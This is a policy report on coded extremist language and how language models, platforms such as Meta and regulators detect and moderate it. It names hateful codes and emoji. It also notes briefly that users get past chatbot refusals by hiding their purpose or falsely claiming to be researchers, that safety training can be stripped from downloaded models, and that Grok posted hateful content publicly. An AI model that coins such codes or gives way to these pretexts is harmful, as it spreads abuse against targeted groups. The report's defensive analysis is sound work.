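Language models help moderators most when a code has no innocent use. GPT-5.4 can decode most altered spellings, and Fillies and colleagues showed that heavier disguises leave the writer with fewer readers. A made-up word becomes easier to decode once people use it in public, and even a blocklist can then catch it.

When Wu and Sun let GPT-4o invent slang freely, it mostly coined new words. Extremists who took a chatbot's first suggestions might therefore get the kind of code that is easiest to detect later, unless they asked for ordinary words instead.

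Ordinary words with a second meaning are difficult for both people and machines to interpret. If someone writes only that they have been "noticing" things lately, the sentence doesn't contain enough information for even a better model to determine what they meant. The writer's other posts or the replies might help, but most of these tests showed the detector a single post or sentence. After lexical laundering, two people may post the same sentence, one using a word as a code and the other as harmless slang, so no rule based only on the text can classify both correctly.

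Discovering new codes matters most if models make them easier to coin. Llama-3.3 needed about ten posts to explain most of the incel terms, but someone first had to pick out the terms and collect the posts. EarShot and the American University program both search near known codes, and the American University program keeps only frequent phrases. They would probably miss hundreds of rare codes scattered across small groups.

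None of these studies measured how long a new code went unnoticed, with or without a model's help. If models helped extremists coin a term a day faster but helped moderators recognise it a month sooner, the code would be useful for less time, even if detectors still missed it on the day it appeared.

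## What platforms and regulators do

A moderator who learns from a language model that "juice" probably means "Jews" still needs a rule that justifies removing the post. Most large platforms ban hatred in general terms and publish little about particular codes. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the fullest record because it answers questions from the Oversight Board, an independent body it created to review its decisions. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond to its wider recommendations, though it doesn't have to adopt them.

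### What the written rules cover

Meta's current rule, *Hateful Conduct*, bans attacks on people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. In the one sentence on codes, Meta explains that it sometimes treats certain words or phrases as proxies for a protected characteristic "based on local nuance". It doesn't list the proxies or explain who chooses them. In the introduction to its *Community Standards*, Meta adds that it may remove "ambiguous or implicit language" when context makes the meaning reasonably clear.

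A moderator therefore has to decode the post and then check whether the decoded statement is banned. If "globalists" means Jews, "globalists control the banks" breaks Meta's ban on claims that Jewish people control financial institutions. "I hate globalists" is less clear, because Meta deleted "I hate" from its examples of banned contempt when it rewrote the rule in January 2025. Meta's list of banned statements is now much shorter than before. The current text still mentions offline violence in its definition of harmful stereotypes, although Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections* reports that the rewrite removed every mention of it.

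The other large platforms also use general wording. TikTok's 2024 guidelines covered implied statements that demean a protected group. YouTube bans conspiracy theories that call a protected group evil, as well as stereotypes that promote hatred. X bans repeated slurs, tropes and other content meant to degrade a protected group. Staff at each company decide whether a particular word is coded, sometimes with outside help. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, is a trusted partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

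None of the four companies publishes a full list of the codes it acts on. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Lebanon, complains that Meta has refused for years to disclose the terms it bans outright. Meta has argued against publishing its list of hateful organisations, saying this would help people evade enforcement and could endanger its staff. Secrecy may slow some evaders down, but it also prevents outsiders from checking which codes are missing from the lists or out of date.

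### "Zionist" as a proxy

"Zionist" often refers to a supporter of a political movement, whom Meta's users may criticise, but some people use it as a proxy for Jews. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta to remove content targeting ‘Zionists’ with antisemitic tropes*, Meta used to treat the word as a proxy only when a post compared Zionists to rats or the context clearly showed that the writer meant Jews or Israelis.

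In July 2024 Meta widened the rule to remove attacks on Zionists that were not explicitly about the political movement and that used antisemitic stereotypes or threatened Jews or Israelis with harm, according to KSL's *Meta expands hate speech policy to remove more posts targeting 'Zionists'*. Someone who wrote that Zionists secretly ran the media could no longer defend the post by citing the word's political meaning. The rule still allowed people to use "Zionist" in ordinary political argument, which a blocklist could not have done.

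Platforms still find it hard to separate coded hate speech from political speech. Meta's *Update from the Policy Forum on our approach to ‘Zionist’* reports that the company could not decide how to treat "Zionists are war criminals" and referred the question to the Oversight Board. An anonymous moderator had told The Intercept that earlier internal guidance left "very little wiggle room for criticism of Zionism". In a similar dispute, Israel National News' *Meta Oversight Board* reports that the Board let posts with "From the river to the sea" stay up because the phrase can have different meanings.

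Meta's current public rule doesn't contain the word "Zionist", so users can't tell from it that the word may count as a proxy, or whether moderators still apply the 2024 guidance unchanged.

### Waiting for a report

On 7 January 2025 Meta also changed how it enforces its rules. Until then, its software looked for all kinds of hateful posts and removed them automatically. Meta told the Oversight Board that the software still detects possible violations, but that the company now removes them in response to reports from users or trusted partners (Oversight Board, *Emojis Targeting Black People*, 2026). It makes exceptions for countries in crisis and for some high-risk trends. Meta also has its classifiers prioritize explicit hatred to reduce wrongful removals.

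This change probably protects coded language more than open abuse. Anyone can recognise and report an open slur, but the people who best understand a new code are usually the ones who like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 people who dislike hateful posts see one, and that each person who recognises it has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If the post uses an open slur that all 800 recognise, Meta can expect about eight reports. If it uses a code that only 20 recognise, there is an 82 per cent chance that nobody reports it.

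Meta told the Board that it had also begun to use language models more widely to check enforcement decisions. The models mainly review posts that other systems have already flagged for removal. This can keep a harmless post from being removed, but it won't find a coded post that hasn't been flagged.

The Board has not endorsed the January changes. It asked Meta to analyse their effect on human rights, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*.

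### Three lists of symbols

Meta keeps internal lists of symbols associated with groups and ideologies it has banned, such as Nazism and white nationalism. It described these lists to the Oversight Board for the Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025). In the table, a "strike" is a penalty recorded against the user's account.

| List | Symbols on it | Who judges them | If posted without caption or context |
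|---|---|---|---|
| First, very short | Notorious emblems that banned groups use heavily | Ordinary moderators | Removed, with a strike if the symbol is the main focus |
| Second, much longer | Symbols used mostly in connection with a banned group or ideology | Ordinary moderators | Removed without a strike |
| Third, very short | Symbols that are also common in harmless contexts | Specialists | Removed without a strike |

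Codes like "cosmopolitan" resemble the entries on the third list because they also have a common innocent use. Specialists can weigh the context, but only after someone sends them the post.

The Board considered three Instagram posts. One, from 2016, showed a woman with a scarf over her face, the words "Slavic Army" and a Kolovrat, a type of swastika that neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use. Another, from 2024, combined the Odal rune, an old letter that the Nazis adopted, with a swastika necklace, a picture of an assault rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The third offered prints of the same rune for sale and gave a history of it that left out its Nazi use.

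Meta removed the Kolovrat and "Defend Europe" posts and left up the prints, and the Board agreed with all three decisions. The Board did not rely on the rune alone in either case where it appeared. In the "Defend Europe" post, it found that several signals together glorified white supremacy, although each might have been acceptable alone. Some members would have left up the Kolovrat post because they did not think Slavic pride automatically implies white nationalism.

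Meta continuously updates its second list, but it had never completed a systematic audit of the first or third. It also lacked data detailed enough to show how often it wrongly removed harmless uses of the symbols. The Board told Meta to use evidence to decide which symbols to list, audit all three lists periodically and remove symbols that no longer belonged. The Board also asked for an alert when a listed symbol led to a surge of wrongful removals, and for a public explanation of the whole process.

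In its *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta promised only to assess whether these changes were feasible. It said it already had an alarm for wrongful matches in its stored collections of banned images and videos. It agreed to a separate recommendation to publish a clearer definition of "references" to banned groups.

Meta's overall record on the Board's advice sounds better than this. Meta says in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of 326 recommendations. That would include a commitment to explore whether it could audit a list, even if no audit followed.

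### Implicit comparisons and the monkey emoji

Moderators can also miss a hateful comparison that uses no obscure code. The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) concerned a Facebook post that depicted ethnic Serbs as rats. About 40 moderators had judged it acceptable, apparently because they thought the rule required an explicit comparison. The Board advised Meta to tell moderators that implicit references to a protected group also count if people would reasonably understand them.

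Similar mistakes happened three years later. In May 2025 a Brazilian Facebook user posted a film clip in which two men argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising in Brazilian football, and the caption was a monkey emoji. The post had over 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it. In Ireland, an Instagram user commented on a video condemning a racist incident. The user looked forward to "glorious fun" in the street with Black people, using monkey emojis to represent them, and 62 people reported the comment.

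Meta's classifier rated the Brazilian post harmless. It took no action on the Irish comment because it did not identify the language as English with enough confidence. Meta didn't prioritise the users' reports for human review, and when the users appealed, moderators left both posts up. A routing fault had also sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta removed both posts in July 2025, after the Board had chosen the cases. In February 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should not have left them up.

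Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji, along with the banana, as a possible way to compare people to animals. Faster recognition of new codes would not have helped in this case, because the failure came from software, routing and reviewers who misapplied the guidance.

The monkey emoji's meaning still depended on context. The Board reviewed popular posts containing it from the year to October 2025 and found that most featured animal videos, memes and pranks. Some posts about Black people used it to demean them, others used it to discuss racism, and some apparently came from Black users joking about themselves.

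The Board advised Meta to audit the data that trains its classifiers and add new hateful uses of emoji in all languages. It also asked for better coordination against hate campaigns whose targets aren't named, and for active monitoring during events such as the 2026 football World Cup. In an April 2026 update to its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), Meta promised to fully implement the advice on training data and sporting events, and said it was already doing what the Board asked on hate campaigns.

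Meta's promise about training data is weaker than "in full" suggests. The Board wanted the detailed results of a first audit, but Meta agreed only to consider how to share relevant insights confidentially. Meta also said it generally updates the data every day with content from users' reports. This should help with codes that users recognise, but codes that nobody reports could still be missing from the data.

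In *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, published on the tournament's opening day, Board member Owono (2026) welcomed the two commitments but objected that Meta's answer on campaigns left a gap in protection for people whom abusers target without naming them.

### Language models as moderators

Meta plans to rely much more on AI tools built on language models, and less on outside contractors, to moderate content, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online and can follow rapidly changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. Meta will let these systems lead enforcement only where they have consistently beaten its existing methods in tests.

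The results Meta published with this plan cover other problems and include no figure for coded hate. For example, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, and another caught more than twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did.

The Oversight Board's *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* called for regular audits based on actual performance and warned about bias and invented answers. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. On 1 October 2026 it opened an inquiry into the use of language models by all social media companies. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists coded language, sarcasm and humour among the models' known weaknesses. The Board asked the public how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person,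 and how to audit them. The inquiry will end in non-binding guidance for the industry.

CyberWell sent the inquiry several examples of coded hate. One was an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with a juice box emoji to represent Jews. Another was an Arabic post that praised an attacker and put dots between the letters to get past automated moderation, much as Islamic State supporters break up their text. An earlier submission from CyberWell covered nine emoji and the code words "juice" and "tiny hat".

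CyberWell recommends that platforms work with subject experts, test their models on slang and dialects, and send difficult posts to human reviewers. It develops datasets and evaluation tools for moderation, so it has an interest in this advice. Its examples are still useful because they show posts that a system could not interpret from the words alone.

### Hidden meanings in EU and UK law

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a post is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state. The Act itself does not define hate speech, but EU countries have agreed to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent or origin. Whether a coded post counts as such incitement depends on what it means in context, and much coded contempt is probably legal.

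Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, anyone can report a post they consider illegal to the platform and explain why. The report makes the platform legally aware of the content only if a careful company could recognise that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Someone reporting a coded post may therefore have to explain the code and point to the surrounding conversation. The Act does not impose a general duty on platforms to monitor everything users post.

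Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess every year how their services might spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, and then reduce those risks. The assessment must take regional and linguistic differences into account. For example, a platform that knew its software missed hateful codes in Polish would struggle to justify a risk assessment that ignored this. The Act does not require platforms to keep a list of codes or update one by a fixed date.

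In January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised code of conduct on illegal hate speech into this system. Its signatories, which include Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, agree to try to review at least two-thirds of notices from approved monitoring groups within 24 hours. They also agree to meet experts who can warn them of new trends, which could help them learn about new coded language early. But the 24 hours begin when a group sends a notice, so a platform could meet the target even if a coded term had gone unnoticed for a year.

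Britain's Online Safety Act puts more emphasis on inference. A platform must treat a post as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that every element of an offence is present, including the required state of mind, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. It must consider all relevant information reasonably available to it. Guidance from Ofcom, the communications regulator, explains how to apply this test to particular offences. The rest of the conversation, complaints or the user's profile might help establish what "juice" meant. If the meaning was still unclear, the platform would lack the grounds it needs to treat the post as illegal.

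Much coded abuse is lawful for adults in Britain too. The offence of stirring up racial hatred, for instance, covers only threatening, abusive or insulting words or behaviour that are intended or likely to stir up such hatred. Under the Act, services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some abusive and hateful content that adults may lawfully post.

### Chatbots and the companies that make them

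Neither law was written mainly for a person asking a chatbot for a new coded word. The EU Act covers services that carry, store or search for information, and a chatbot that only writes an answer for one user doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. A chatbot that also searches the web may fit better. If a chatbot posts its answers on a social network, as Grok did on X, the network has to consider those posts when it assesses its risks.

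The British position is similar. Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers AI-generated posts that users share with one another, chatbots that users make available to other users, and AI tools that search several websites. This left out some chatbots that interact only with the person using them. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Even under those duties, a private answer containing an invented insult would seldom be illegal by itself, so the law would matter mainly when somebody posted the term.

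AI developers' rules reach further than the law, because a company can forbid lawful uses of its product. Google bans the use of its generative AI to produce hate speech. OpenAI's policies forbid threats, harassment and hate-based violence, and Anthropic's forbid the promotion of hateful behaviour. These rules ban purposes, so they apply whether or not the wording is coded. Someone who openly asked for a new way to demean an ethnic group would break Google's and Anthropic's rules, and probably OpenAI's. Users may get around such bans by not stating their purpose.

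OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on people who misuse their models. Up to late 2025, the main cases were covert propaganda, fraud and hacking, not inventing hateful codes. Meta's summary of its threat report for early 2026 is similar. The closest case is a Pakistani network that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos. Investigators who write these reports look for organised networks, so they would have little reason to include one user who asked for a coded nickname.

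### What transparency reports count

Platforms publish many figures about moderation, but few concern coded language. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. This is a percentage of all content, not of removals, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion pieces would be 200 million wrongful removals. The figure also leaves out hateful posts that Meta failed to remove.

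Meta estimates prevalence for some of its rules, meaning the share of content views that go to posts that break them. In the last quarter of 2025, violent and graphic content accounted for 0.15 to 0.16 per cent of views on Facebook. A prevalence figure for hate would be more useful if it separated coded language from open abuse, although it would still miss unrecognised codes.

The European rules do not require platforms to count coded posts separately. Very large platforms have to report indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language, and signatories of the hate speech code are to break down their data by the characteristic under attack, such as race or religion.

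Outside researchers have occasionally made such counts. The English footballers' union and the data company Signify studied tweets sent to players in 2020 and found more than 3,000 that were explicitly abusive. The Board's emoji decision cites their finding that 56 per cent of these tweets were racist and that 29 per cent of the racist ones used emoji. That comes to about 490 tweets, or 16 per cent of the abusive tweets. Some of those emoji were presumably plain insults that needed no decoding, so this is only a rough measure of coded abuse.

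To measure how quickly a platform responds to a code, researchers would need to know when it was first used hatefully, when the company recognised it and when moderators began to catch it. The Board's cases give dates only for individual posts. The Kolovrat post stayed up for more than eight years and the emoji posts for about two months, but Meta removed all three because they were going before the Board. The Kolovrat post also had fewer than 100 views, so it may have stayed up so long only because hardly anyone saw it.

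Comparisons over time will also soon become harder. Meta has started using AI to measure prevalence, beginning with the reports that come after the March 2026 reports. If the new method detects more codes, measured hate could rise even if users post no more of it.

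## Proposed remedies and their costs

Nobody can stop people from thinking up code words, so most proposed remedies aim to limit a code's spread. That focus fits the case histories and corpus studies, in which coining a term was rarely the slow step. These remedies mainly harm people who use the same words innocently, including members of the groups the codes are used against.

### Following terms from forums to platforms

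Benzoni's main recommendation is to watch how vocabulary spreads. A monitoring team would record the terms used on fringe forums and look for them on large platforms. If a term that had been dormant on forums for years suddenly became common elsewhere, the team would treat this as an early warning. Benzoni also suggests tracking the accounts that carry terms from one platform to another.

This approach avoids much of the base-rate problem because analysts check terms instead of individual posts. As a hypothetical example, if a team followed 5,000 forum terms and 1 per cent of them became more common elsewhere each month for innocent reasons, it would get 50 false alarms a month. If three other terms were spreading with a hateful meaning, only about one alert in 18 would be right, but a small team could read all 53.

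Such a system might have flagged "goyslop" well before most people heard it, but it would have given little warning of "gorillion", whose use on X jumped as soon as the war in Gaza began. Benzoni studied terms whose history was already known, and nobody seems to have run such a system on live data and counted how many of its alerts were right.

Some evidence suggests that tracking people and words together helps. *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (2024) describes a model that learns from both who talks to whom and how their words change. The model did significantly better in three tests than systems that ignored social ties or treated word meanings as fixed. The paper also cites research suggesting that the manosphere, a loose network of misogynist communities that includes incels, coins terms faster than other extremist groups, so a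 team with few analysts might start there.

People who carry coded terms from 4chan to other platforms are hard to identify because 4chan users have no accounts. A team could see who posted a term early on X, but it would have to guess whether that person also used 4chan. Early users also include journalists, researchers and people who argue with extremists. Keeping files on all of them would seriously invade their privacy, whereas counting how often a term appears on each platform requires no names. A team could start with the counts and look at accounts only after a term had triggered an alert.

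### Shared lists of terms

A shared database would let a company that recognises a code warn the others. Without one, each company has to discover the code itself or negotiate separate data-sharing agreements. Raúl Burgos, a security policy manager at Meta, told SecurityBrief UK that an agreement between two organisations normally takes two years. Journalists exposed the company-name code of 2016 within two weeks, so a two-year negotiation would finish too late to help against a code like that.

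Burgos was praising an exchange that shares information about online fraud. Singapore's government technology agency has given it 180,000 signals linked to real scams, and other participants have used them to identify at least 80,000 more accounts, sites and other resources that scammers use. Companies that combat terrorism also share hashes, digital fingerprints that let them recognise a known video or image. James Stevenson, writing for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, lists hash sharing among the defences already in use. But a juice box emoji is usually harmless, while a scam website is harmful wherever someone posts the link.

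Many terms on existing lists of abusive language also have neutral meanings. Franzese and colleagues merged nine such lists into one with 21,263 entries. After they removed plurals, very short words and words without a suitable dictionary entry, 6,696 remained. At least 2,503 of these, more than a third, had both a derogatory and a neutral meaning. A useful database would therefore need to record each term's innocent uses, some example posts and the date someone last checked the entry.

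Checking entries takes continuing work, and a public list attracts political pressure. At the end of September 2025 the ADL withdrew its online Glossary of Extremism and Hate, and everyone who relied on its more than 1,000 entries on groups, movements and ideas lost them at once. According to JTA's *ADL deletes ‘Glossary of Extremism and Hate’ amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025), the ADL said that many entries were out of date and that people had intentionally misrepresented other entries. Elon Musk had called the ADL a hate group the day before, and conservatives had spent days attacking its entry on Turning Point USA, the organisation founded by the murdered activist Charlie Kirk.

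Public lists of coded terms may draw attention to the codes, as publicity did for the triple parentheses, but keeping the lists secret would leave the people targeted unable to recognise them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish entries for codes that are already well known and share newer ones only with moderators and vetted researchers. Outsiders could not check the restricted entries for mistakes, so an independent auditor would have to.

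Czerwinsky and Macdonald want AI companies and social media platforms to share warnings routinely, with contributions from researchers and people who work to prevent violence. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, has a partial model. Its *Year Six Working Groups* describes a group set up in 2026 to improve threat detection and information sharing, which includes the forum's member companies and platforms preparing to join the forum. Czerwinsky and Macdonald point out that niche platforms are unlikely to join formal channels, so researchers would have to share what they learn from those platforms.

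Having AI companies and platforms share information through the same channel could also help to show whether language models speed up the creation of coded extremist language. An AI company may see someone request a coded insult, and a platform may see the word spread, but neither sees both. To connect the two, the AI company would have to disclose something from a private conversation. Sharing only the word, and only after it had appeared in public, would limit the intrusion.

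### Accounts instead of words

A user's other posts may settle what a single remark about "noticing" things means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the people who come to a moderator's attention are extremists, and that an expression is ten times as common among extremists as among others. One use of it raises the probability that the writer is an extremist to about 34 per cent. Three such expressions, if independent of one another, would raise it to 98 per cent.

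The signals used to flag antisemitic accounts are not independent. Someone who monitors antisemitism may post more coded terms than most antisemites do, in order to explain them. A program that added up the signals would put the ADL near the top of its list of suspected antisemites, so a person has to read the posts before the platform acts.

Platforms have had some success acting against accounts, as when Facebook banned boogaloo groups. CyberWell complains in its comment to the Oversight Board that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings that repeatedly post hateful content. These accounts matter most if a few influencers start or popularise most codes.

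A mistaken ban removes everything a person has to say on a platform, a much heavier penalty than removing one post. Platforms could take smaller steps first, such as no longer recommending the account to strangers. Acting against accounts also does little about a term like "goyslop" once thousands of people with no other extremist posts have picked it up.

### What wider filters remove by mistake

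A platform could catch more codes by making its filters more sensitive, but filters already remove a lot of harmless speech. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The table shows results for two of their collections, one of mostly explicit abuse and one of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or coded messages.

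| Service | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44% | 20% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 77% | 4% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 61% | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 41% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective API | 42% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

In the collection of implicit hate, OpenAI's service rarely flagged harmless posts but missed more than half of the hateful ones. Google's service missed fewer because it flagged posts more readily, including half of the harmless ones. In another collection, partly written by machine, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Used as a filter, it would remove most discussion by and about the people it is supposed to protect.

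The researchers also read a sample of the mistakes. Posts that challenged hate speech accounted for 6 to 9 per cent of each service's false alarms, and dialect for 1 to 7 per cent. Up to 10 per cent were reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Moderation programs and other users also disproportionately flag posts in which people describe racism they have experienced.

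This test used 2023 versions of OpenAI's and Google's services. Newer language models seem to make fewer mistakes, though researchers have tested them on different posts. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. When the researchers kept the sentence the same and changed only the group, the differences in false alarms nearly disappeared, but the models still missed more hate against some groups than others.

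Another model, MiniMax, misjudged 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations identified the posts as quoting someone, but it still penalised them for repeating the words. News reports and articles explaining a code could be misjudged for the same reason.

Reclaimed slurs are still difficult to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the systems' agreement with the majority judgement ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use. It was poorly suited to the task because it was built mainly to check conversations with chatbots, but a platform might still buy a tool that is no better suited.

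Clearer instructions helped only some of the systems. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved GPT-4o's performance but worsened Llama 3's. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, from an F1 of 0.45 to 0.64, when told that reclaimed language did not break the rules, but it also became more lenient towards derogatory uses. A platform therefore can't assume that a better-written policy will improve a model's judgement.

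The posts came from an earlier study, *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), which found that community members often disagreed with one another. On a similar scale, their agreement was 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.06 for the one against Black people. The 21 people who labelled the posts came from networks of AI researchers and are not a representative sample. Still, their disagreement partly explains the systems' low scores, since a different handful of people might have produced a different majority. It also makes the systems' particularly poor results for the slur against Black people weak evidence of bias.

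An exemption for reclaimed words can also let abuse through. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a program for recognising reclaimed slurs, which passed several openly hostile Italian tweets. One was from a user who hoped the coronavirus would clear out gay and lesbian people.

Supporters of wider detection can reply that a flag needn't lead to removal. A platform could use a sensitive filter to select posts for human review and remove only those whose extremist meaning is clear from context. This would protect many innocent users, but it requires paying reviewers. It also works only if the reviewers know the community's language well enough to correct the filter's mistakes.

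### Judging the purpose of a request

AI companies could also train their models to refuse to help with coded hatred. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want separate tests for each kind of extremism because a generic category such as "violent extremist content" hides differences in language and symbols. A tester who knew incel vocabulary might spot a harmful answer that a general test would miss. Developers would publish the results in system cards, the documents they release with new models.

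A request for a new nickname for an ethnic group may look harmless by itself, but the user's earlier complaints about that group would make its purpose much clearer, so such tests also need whole conversations. Windeler and Rice are building a set of simulated conversations in which users glorify attacks, argue for violent extremism or justify violence as an answer to grievances. The experts who review the scenarios include people who have worked directly with those leaving violent movements.

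A user can open a new conversation or give a false reason, such as claiming to be a researcher, which raised compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. A stricter model would refuse more extremists, but also more novelists, teachers and moderators who need to understand coded language. Developers could refuse fewer of these legitimate users by letting models explain documented codes but not invent new ones for use against a real group.

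Safeguards in a company's product don't affect people who download a model and run it themselves. Anyone can remove the safety training from such a model, and it may then refuse almost nothing. But many people use whatever tool is easiest, as 4chan users did when they wrote hateful songs with ChatGPT.

A user can still invent a coded term if a chatbot refuses to help. Refusals would probably be more effective against requests for hundreds of posts that repeat or teach a code, since writing those by hand takes effort. Developers also have full control over what their own chatbots post publicly, and Grok's posts in 2025 reached far more people than a private answer would have.

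### Data for researchers

Participants at an April 2026 meeting on AI and extremism complained that platforms give governments and researchers little information, according to Wilton Park's *Artificial intelligence, online platforms and extremist content* (2026). Sharing more would not directly slow the creation of coded language, but the lack of information makes the other remedies hard to evaluate.

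Researchers would need the dates when a platform recognised and removed each code, records of individual accounts over time, and deleted posts. Without the deleted posts, the codes that moderators caught fastest would be missing. AI companies could add counts of how often users asked for coded insults, without releasing the conversations.

The main risk is to privacy. Deleted posts include things people regretted posting, and a file of users who write in code would help an authoritarian government find dissidents. Platforms could let approved researchers analyse the data on a secure system and take away only overall results, but this would exclude most journalists and small monitoring groups, who have often been the first to expose a code.

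### Teaching people to recognise the pattern

Benzoni also recommends teaching audiences how laundering works, because explaining one term at a time will always come too late. The main lesson is that a word can look innocent without having an innocent history. This teaching affects whether people adopt such words, and it should work best on those who picked one up without knowing where it came from. Someone who uses "goyslop" only to complain about junk food may well stop after learning the accusation behind it, but a committed antisemite will not.

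Stevenson mentions teaching based on *Bad News*, a game about disinformation, and says such programmes have reported making people less susceptible to it. This evidence is indirect because a code, unlike a false story, isn't something readers can check for truth. Nobody seems to have tested whether similar lessons help people recognise coded language or make them less likely to repeat it.

Such lessons could also make people too suspicious. A term that looks innocent can have a hateful history, but that history doesn't prove that the person using it has hateful intent. Most people who say "-maxxing" on TikTok know nothing about incel forums, and accusing them of misogyny would be unfair and probably counterproductive. Teachers could avoid advertising new codes by using old, widely known ones as examples. They could also encourage students to look at what else a person posts before judging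 that person's intent.

### Predicting codes before they appear

Defenders could ask a language model to list codes extremists might use next. Moderators could then recognise a code from that list on its first day of use instead of after a month. The case for doing this would be stronger if extremists were using chatbots to coin terms, because a defender with the same model might get many of the same suggestions.

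Experiments give this idea some support. In the Korean study, groups of agents sometimes arrived at the word people actually use, but the researchers had given them the setting, which a defender would have to guess. For example, no model could have predicted that a Polish politician would use a fire extinguisher on a menorah.

Defenders could discard the most heavily disguised candidates, since Fillies and colleagues would expect most readers not to understand them. Predicting which of the remaining candidates people will adopt is much harder, because a list of words contains no information about who will use them. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), which models how slang spreads across Reddit, assumes that adoption depends on social ties as well as on the term itself.

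Most predictions of new codes would be wrong. If a model proposed 10,000 candidates and they included 10 of the 20 codes that appeared over the next year, one candidate in 1,000 would be right. That might be tolerable for a private watch list that alerted an analyst only when a word's use changed. The same list would work very badly as a blocklist, because many of the candidates would be ordinary words.

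A leaked list of predicted terms would give extremists thousands of ready-made insults, perhaps ranked by how well they were likely to work. Even without a leak, a moderator might repeat a term in a training session, or a company might publish the list as a test set from which later models could learn. If a predicted code then appeared, it would be hard to tell whether the model had correctly predicted it or the project had created it.

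Strict access rules could reduce these risks. Only a few named people would see the candidates, and the system would record who viewed each one and when. These people would run the model on their own computers and never use the list to train another model. They would tell moderators about a term only after somebody outside the project had used it, and delete unused candidates after a fixed time. Publications would report how many predictions came true, but not the terms. The access records would also help show whether a candidate's later appearance was a coincidence.

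A team should first test whether a model can predict documented codes that appeared after its training ended. If it can't predict them better than a simple count of new words on forums, there is no reason to risk inventing new codes. Benzoni suspects that the next "goyslop" already exists. If so, a forum search could find it without anyone having to invent codes.

Prediction is easiest to justify for altered spellings, because a simple program can list them and the list adds little to what an evader could work out alone. It is also reasonable to ask a model, just after a ban or a major news event, which existing words and symbols extremists might adopt, and to delete the answers a few weeks later. Open-ended prediction of new insults is much harder to justify, because it would produce many harmful terms to find a few that moderators might have noticed soon anyway.
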